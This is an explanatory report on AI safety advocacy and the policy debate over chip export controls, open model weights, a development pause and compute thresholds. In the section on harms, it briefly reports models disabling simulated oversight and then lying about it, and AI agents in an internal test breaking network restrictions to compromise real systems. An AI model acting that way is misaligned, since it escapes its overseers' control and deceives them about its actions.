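# What AI safety advocates want on AI chips, open model weights and a pause in frontier development

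## What are the three policies, and who are the advocates?

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for government policy to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether from people misusing a system or from a system that people can no longer control. Much of their work concerns three policies. Export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to other countries; the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. Limits on publishing model weights would stop developers from putting some trained models online for anyone to download. A pause would halt the development of more powerful models until a set date, or until developers meet a condition, such as showing that they can control what they build. A pause differs from a ban, which has no planned end, and from "pacing", a word that company leaders took up in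 2026, which means slowing progress without stopping it. Advocates disagree among themselves about all of these.

### How a frontier model is made

The dispute concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions instead of doing one job. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so it can lose that status when a rival releases a better one.

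Making an AI model starts with chips. They supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, and few companies can produce them. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, a strategy document from a campaign group, says that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used in training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. That overstates Nvidia's position, since Google trains models on chips of its own design, but the supply chain involves so few companies that a handful of governments could control it. Export controls apply at this stage, before training begins.

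The next step is the training run. A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a number for its strength. During training, software measures the model's errors on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts these numbers to reduce the errors. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A pause would apply to these runs, and many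 proposals identify them by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

A training run produces the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The weights are enough to run the model and to modify it. A developer can keep them private and sell access through a website or a programming interface, or publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". People often call such models open-source, but strictly, that term also requires the training code, information about the data and a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models don't qualify, because Meta published the weights without the training code and attached restrictive conditions. Nobody can recall weights once copies have spread, so a limit on publication has to apply before release.

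Running a finished model, known as inference, also requires chips. Newer "reasoning" systems work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results in mathematics and programming but takes more compute per answer. A shortage of chips therefore limits what a country or company can do with a model as well as which models it can train.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the link between chips and capability. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it lets developers with less compute follow closely behind.

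The three policies also overlap. PauseAI sees two routes to a pause, a treaty and the chip supply chain. It argues that if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped, the whole industry would have to stop.

### The harms advocates want to prevent

Fears of misuse centre on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Researchers have also used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that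 studies of how much AI helps with real weapons development are rare, expensive and legally constrained, and that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up skilled attackers or enables unskilled ones. It also says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyber operations.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A system would need the ability to escape oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the chance. The tendency can arise without a malicious designer. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended, which researchers call misalignment.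 In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree about whether such faults in far more capable systems could plausibly lead to human extinction. The report, whose evidence stops in December 2025, concluded that systems still lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* recounts a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. People regained control, so the incident doesn't meet the definition, but it happened on real networks and nobody had staged it as a demonstration.

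Advocates also fear that a race will lead developers to cut safety work. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face the same choice with respect to other countries. Much of the damage from an accident would fall on outsiders, which gives a developer less reason to pay to prevent it. Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek news report, quotes a former software engineer at a San Francisco protest in November 2026 as saying that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States does, China takes it. He concluded that only a treaty would work. The race could also make the other harms more likely, because a hurried developer is likely to cut short its testing and security work.

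Advocates and their opponents overlap most in their arguments about concentration of power. Advocates worry that a few companies, or a government that commands them, could use very capable AI to escape any check on their power. *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (The National, 2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's preliminary finding that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns of authoritarian states building stronger models than the United States, which is an argument for export controls. But according to *Open letters about AI development*, by the programmer Willison (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies defended open-weight models in July 2026 on the ground that closed ones leave critical technology with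 a few providers. People who share a worry about concentration can therefore still disagree about which of the three policies to support.

### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It is a network of local groups that hold lawful protests and write to politicians, and it wants a halt to frontier development until developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It says almost all existing AI would stay legal. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they would exchange the pause for a better instrument if one appeared. They chose it partly because a movement needs a single clear demand. The organisation had spent under $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, and they wrote that its money would last until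 October 2026. PauseAI US, a separate body with its own leadership, describes itself in *Donate to help pause AI* as a grassroots nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers for an international pause.

Stop AI broke away over tactics. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted civil disobedience that would break the law; Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told the reporters of Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she had expelled them. They started the new group in 2024. Stop AI calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation and wants governments to ban permanently the development of artificial general intelligence, by which it means AI smarter than humans. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked those offices down after threats from a person linked to the group, and Stop AI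 denounced him and said that it had informed the authorities. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* covers the episode and profiles the main campaigns. (Transformer is a newsletter whose own funding comes largely from a major funder of AI safety work.)

ControlAI, which grew out of the AI company Conjecture in 2023, prefers lobbying to protest marches. Its *About Us* page describes it as a nonprofit that drafts legislation, produces videos and lobbies policymakers. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* covers a bill against "artificial superintelligence" that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.

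The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the research organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who sum up their view of superintelligence in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In May 2026 MIRI proposed a draft international agreement modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable in 2025 to inform and organise the public about society-wide risks from AI. Evitable, PauseAI and Stop AI helped organise a San Francisco march in July 2026 that drew about 350 people, according to *San Francisco*, a report on the small German site rf-news.

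These campaigners sometimes protest alongside people who oppose the industry for other reasons. In February 2026, PauseAI protested in London with Pull the Plug, a British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* distinguishes safety campaigners, who fear threats to humanity as a whole, from ethics campaigners, who put immediate harms first.

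### Broader groups, institutes and companies

The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause and inspired PauseAI's demand. It has since gathered scientists, faith leaders and artists behind a call to prohibit superintelligence. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, contrasts AI tools for science and medicine, which many people want, with systems that companies design to replace people. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the short May 2023 statement on AI risk that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign and now works on AI legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for rules on AI.

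Policy institutes make much of the detailed argument about chips and weights. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is an American think tank that works only on AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) studies national security and approaches chips as a matter of competition with China. Researchers at all three publish under their own names and do not necessarily agree with their colleagues, let alone with a campaign for a pause.

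Some advocates also work at AI companies. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI is used to build better AI. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. These people know the technology well but also have money at stake in it. For example, Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which lets competitors imitate the models it sells. The security argument for a crackdown may still be right, but Anthropic would gain either way. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

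### Who opposes them

Developers of open models, and many researchers who depend on those models, oppose limits on publishing weights. The signatories of the July 2026 letter argued that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and build safeguards, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They wrote during a dispute over Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI signed later, the same summer that its chief scientist asked for pacing. Chip makers have a direct financial stake. Nvidia has lobbied against export controls, which reduce its sales, and it gains customers when more organisations run models on their own hardware.

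The Trump administration has generally favoured fast development over binding safety rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. But the open-model companies can't count on the administration's support either, since Willison read their letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights.

Other opponents expect large benefits from faster progress. The UN panel that warned of catastrophic harm also found that AI is already speeding up drug and vaccine development, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Someone who expects such gains to continue would see a pause as harming patients by delaying their treatment.

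## Why govern AI through computing power?

Export controls, and most designs for a pause, depend on the claim that governments can control chips more easily than any other input to an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for this claim in detail. Its 19 authors, who came from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities, wrote that they disagreed about which of the policies it describes, if any, would be desirable.

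### What makes chips governable

Compute is detectable because frontier training runs use data centres that draw a great deal of power. The type of data centre used for GPT-4 probably exceeded 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres were that large in 2023.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. Once someone publishes data or an algorithm, by contrast, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute is quantifiable too, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Nobody has a good way to count talent, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to control it. Finally, only a few firms make the chips.

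Sastry and colleagues argue that these four properties give governments three abilities. Visibility means knowing who is building powerful models. Allocation means changing who gets compute, for instance by subsidising it for medical research. They also count slowing the overall pace of progress as allocation. Enforcement means stopping a developer who breaks the rules, which could one day involve chips that can't be used in a very large training run unless several parties approve it.

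A government could instead regulate how people use finished models, as it does with most products. The authors expect such rules but don't think they are enough for the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on modest hardware that is hard to detect, and anyone who steals the weights will ignore the conditions of use. Some dangers also arise inside a company before it releases a model. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal OpenAI test.

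### The supply chain

The chip supply chain starts with ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a manufacturer could make advanced chips without them, though much less efficiently.

TSMC buys the machines and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in the same package as the processor so that data reaches the processor quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

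Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. That figure excludes Google's own AI chips, which are a different type of processor. Cloud companies are at the end of the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the data centres outside China that could train large models, and most developers rented chips from such companies instead of buying them.

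New suppliers can't quickly enter the hardest steps of chipmaking, so a government that blocks access to one of those steps can expect the block to hold for some years, though probably not forever. The paper lists smuggling and the growth of separate supply chains among the likely responses, and a restricted country has the strongest reason to pay for an alternative.

### Counting a training run

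Laws apply these ideas through compute thresholds, which require someone to count operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For a language model the estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words that the model processes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the parts of this formula. Passing one token through the network costs about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter costs about 4 more.

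Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation uses active parameters because many current models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parts. If this model had a trillion parameters in total and a regulator used that number by mistake, the result would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times too high. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no policy at the time explained how to count such models.

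A regulator can check the figure from the hardware side by multiplying the number of chips, the number of seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the further training of existing models, gives the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of these chips would train the example model in about 31 days.

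### What the thresholds require

The example model exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as in force. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The developer may also try to show that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

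The same model would trigger no requirements under California's SB 53, whose threshold is 10²⁶ operations, about four times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which took effect in January 2026. Any developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's three sponsoring organisations.

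New York's RAISE Act has the same computing-power threshold as California's law and mostly the same duties, because Governor Hochul negotiated amendments to align the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's law is stricter in places. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 its safety duties are not yet in force.

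None of these laws caps the size of a training run. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but a company that files one and pays its share of the costs can train a model of any size.

### Reporting and customer checks

The United States briefly had a federal reporting system, created by President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and revoked by his successor. The order told companies to notify the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, share the results of safety tests and report large computing clusters. It also called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The California and New York laws impose duties on developers, not cloud companies.

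Some governance researchers still support customer checks. Sastry and colleagues draw on a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for "know your customer" rules like those banks follow. A cloud company would identify who was renting its chips and report very large jobs to a regulator. It already has most of the information because it bills by the chip-hour, and a job that used 10,000 chips for a month would be easy to notice. It can often tell training from inference too, since a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby. After an accident, the provider could find the customer responsible and shut the system down.

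A developer could evade this by dividing a run among several providers, none of which would see the total. The reports would also be valuable to spies, because they would show which companies were ahead and what they were planning.

Privacy is a further objection. A regulator that only counts chip-hours learns little about anyone's work, but inspecting the computation itself could expose medical records or trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues call naive versions of such monitoring "potentially disastrous". They would exempt small-scale computing and invest in cryptographic methods that let a developer prove how much compute it used without revealing what it used it for.

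The same paper warns that control over compute concentrates power. An official who decides who gets chips can favour allies or shut out critics, and an incumbent company could lobby for rules that keep competitors small. These concerns apply much more to chip allocation and remote shut-off than to the reporting duties now in law. Even so, SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The exemption protects trade secrets, but it leaves outsiders with only anonymised annual summaries to judge the regulator's work.

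### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more training compute means more risk. Heim and Koessler, who were both at GovAI, split this assumption into three steps. More compute lowers a model's error in training, lower error usually brings greater capability, and greater capability usually brings greater risk. Each step is only approximate, so they call compute a "very crude" proxy. They defend it because a developer can calculate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and nobody can reduce it much without getting a weaker model, at least with the methods available at the time. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, which would put the final run of the example model near $17 million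 before salaries and failed experiments.

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks compute is too poor a proxy to use in this way. She wrote that governments had never justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that researchers have a bad record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it concerns parameters rather than compute, and training a small model on enough text can take a great deal of compute. But small models did improve, and the best of those below 13 billion parameters doubled their average score on one public leaderboard in two years, from about 39% to 77%.

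Compute thresholds are harder to apply to biological models. The revoked executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model exceeded it by a factor of six without being obviously more dangerous, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler also doubt that a threshold suits these models, since they need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and too many laboratories could build one. People who mainly fear an engineered pandemic therefore can't rely on compute thresholds alone.

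The two sides differ less than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker wants compute to be one part of an index of risk. Heim and Koessler want it to be an initial filter, after which tests of the model decide what the developer must do. They accuse her of misdescribing laws that already work roughly this way. Their argument is better here, since the EU and California compute thresholds lead mostly to testing and disclosure, and the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake has to do some paperwork.

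A pause would rely much more heavily on the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper subtitled "Building the Pause Button", advocates compute thresholds as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" way to decide where a pause should begin. If the threshold were also a limit, developers could not build a model above it even if the model were harmless. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions based on compute alone, but say that developers should be able to drop them when tests show they are unnecessary.

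### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so the compute needed for a given capability falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency about triples each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model's capabilities a year later with only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU threshold, so the new model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk.

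More recent estimates are both higher and lower than this one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined models' test results into a single capability score and compared it with their training compute. Its central estimate is 6 times a year, and a second method gave 9, with a range from 3 to 40. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the contribution of individual inventions and found a total gain of about 3,360 times, or about 2.3 times a year if spread evenly over ten years. An earlier estimate of the gain over a decade was 22,000 times.

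| Estimate | Yearly gain | FLOP needed to match the example model after one year | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, averaged over ten years | 2.3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 8 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6× | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, second method | 9× (3–40×) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (8 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²³) | 5 months (10 to 3) |

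So the example model's abilities would fall below the threshold within about a year on nearly any of these figures. But progress is less steady than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from the discovery that developers should train smaller models on more data. A regulator who lowered a threshold by a fixed percentage each year would therefore lower it by the wrong amount in most years. The gains were also far smaller for small training runs, which suggests that developers with little compute have benefited least.

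It is unclear whether the compute threshold should be lowered. The largest training runs keep growing, so even a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold would add many more, including models from universities and small firms, while raising it would exempt models whose abilities had worried regulators a year or two before.

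The laws leave updating the thresholds to officials. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to the distribution of each year's models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also suggests this to policymakers. Heim and Koessler discuss a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. A moving threshold suits concerns about unfamiliar abilities at the frontier, but it does little about misuse, because a model that can help with a cyberattack remains just as useful to the attacker after a bigger one appears.

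### Compute outside the main training run

Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training. They said later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. Since then, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software rewards its successes. The *Thomson* report, for example, lists 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP for continued pre-training of an existing model and about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the model's original pre-training, but the reinforcement learning was no longer negligible.

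California and New York count compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards their thresholds, and a recital of the EU Act suggests that it should count there too. Including this compute now looks wiser than the advice to leave it out, but it makes the total harder to count. A model may need many attempts at a problem before one succeeds, and each attempt uses compute before the model learns anything. The *Thomson* developers also used separate chips to run a second model that graded the answers. It is unclear from the text of SB 53 whether a grader's operations count.

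No existing threshold covers inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make the whole approach fail, since a model trained below the threshold may match one above it if it works longer on each problem. However, an older model given 100,000 times more inference compute may not be able to use most of it. Still, *Beyond Training* suggests that with enough repeated attempts and longer reasoning, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training FLOP may need only 10²⁴.

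Extending the threshold to inference would be difficult. The example model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and 600 million such answers would equal the training run. A regulator could not identify one dangerous user by their compute use, and a rule that counted everyone's use together would measure the product's popularity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as further ways around a training threshold.

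Training spread over many sites threatens detection more directly. Developers put their chips close together because communication between distant machines slows training. Reinforcement learning suffers less from this, since separate machines can attempt problems independently and send back only the results. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites an early example, INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2025 on computers around the world. It had 32 billion parameters and began as an existing open model, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model from scratch this way. Hooker warned that tracing such runs may be infeasible when the hardware belongs to many participants.

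## Should exports of AI chips be limited?

US export controls require companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department before selling advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover many chips that foreign firms make with American technology. Some safety advocates support the controls because they fear an authoritarian government could take the lead in AI. Others fear that the controls intensify a race between the US and China.

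### How the rules have changed

The Commerce Department introduced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

The 2022 rules restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as its standard chips but exchanged data more slowly. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 A800s and H800s in about a year. The October 2023 rules stopped those sales by restricting arithmetic speed more tightly, so Nvidia designed the H20. It had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast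 memory, which matters a great deal for running models. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s. The stricter rules therefore limited China's ability to train models much more than its ability to run them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

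US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales, and in July it lifted the restriction. China then restricted H20 imports. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a decision that The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) describes as a reversal of years of policy. The decision seems to have led to few sales. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by the Bloomberg journalist Eastland, reports that Nvidia said in November it had stopped selling H200s to China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

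On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule about chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For a B200 this is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, so the limit is about 330 of these chips. The example model in the previous section needed 10,000 of them to train in a month.

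The data centre's owner also needs permission if it starts such a service after the chips arrive. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, much as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports.

Three bills before Congress would go further. The AI Overwatch Act would bar for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. It would also give Congress a larger role in changing the export rules (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over sales of chipmaking machines to China, and then apply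 American controls to foreign companies. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track where exported chips go.

Support for the bills grew after reports in autumn 2026 about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation. In November the administration commented on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed this one. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy nonprofit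 Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%.

### The case for limits

Dario Amodei made the case for limits most directly in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. He fears that an authoritarian government with the strongest AI could gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. China can make few of the advanced chips needed for training, so he concludes it cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips. Anthropic therefore wants a ban on selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and a crackdown on smuggling.

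Estimates of chip production support his premise. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as US firms in 2026. It adds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

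Amodei's argument for export limits is about which country leads in AI. He claims the limits would reduce misuse only indirectly, because fewer exported chips would mean fewer strong models trained beyond the reach of US law.

Supporters also value the time a lead provides. If American developers are a year or two ahead, they can spend some of that time on testing and security without falling behind. But export controls don't make them spend it that way. The benefit also shrinks with the lead, because a developer that is three months ahead can't spend six months on safety work without losing first place.

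China wants more AI chips than it can make, so the United States could also offer access to them in return for Chinese acceptance of safety rules. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before high-level meetings with Beijing. However, this argument is hard to reconcile with the first one, because someone who thinks China must never have the chips can't credibly offer to sell them.

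### The case against limits

Critics say that controls push China to build its own chip industry faster, because a Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and the revenue pays for better Huawei chips. The argument is plausible, but when the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in July 2025, China restricted imports, which suggests that Beijing wants its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips. Supporters add that controlling chips alone isn't enough, and they also want limits on the memory and chipmaking machines that Huawei needs. Those limits require help from other governments, and they could cost the Dutch machine maker ASML significant sales, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

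The second complaint is lost sales. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. Nvidia lobbied against the Gain AI Act, an earlier bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips, and Congress dropped it from the defence bill in 2025. Nvidia also opposed the rule on remote access, arguing that such limits would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). By early December 2026 the company had signalled that it might support some limits on exports to American adversaries. It did so the week Huang faced questions from Congress, so it is unclear how long the change will last.

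David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, says in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* that the United States will win the AI race with a policy that is "pro-innovation, pro-infrastructure, pro-energy and pro-export". On this view, exports preserve American influence, because countries that build on American chips stay tied to American technology, while countries refused them will turn to a rival supplier. The argument is strongest for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where the alternative to an American data centre may be a Chinese one. It is weaker for China, which already plans to replace American chips, and where every chip sold adds to the compute of America's main competitor. Sacks was also objecting mainly to government approval of new models, which would affect American developers much more directly than export controls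 do.

Some safety advocates object for a different reason. They want the United States and China to agree to slow down together, and they think Beijing will distrust such an offer from a government that is trying to keep China behind. China's reaction to the November 2026 rule gives this view some support. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". But Trump was still due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later, so the rule had not ended contact between the governments.

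Supporters reply that the two policies can coexist. Amodei says that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because they would endanger China too. A country that expects to lose a race may also have more reason to agree to end it. Neither side has strong evidence, since no government has yet offered China a treaty that would stop frontier development in both countries.

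Export controls also fall short for people who want a pause, because they don't slow American developers. If Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it can sell it to a data centre in Texas. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers priority by law.

### China's supply of computing power

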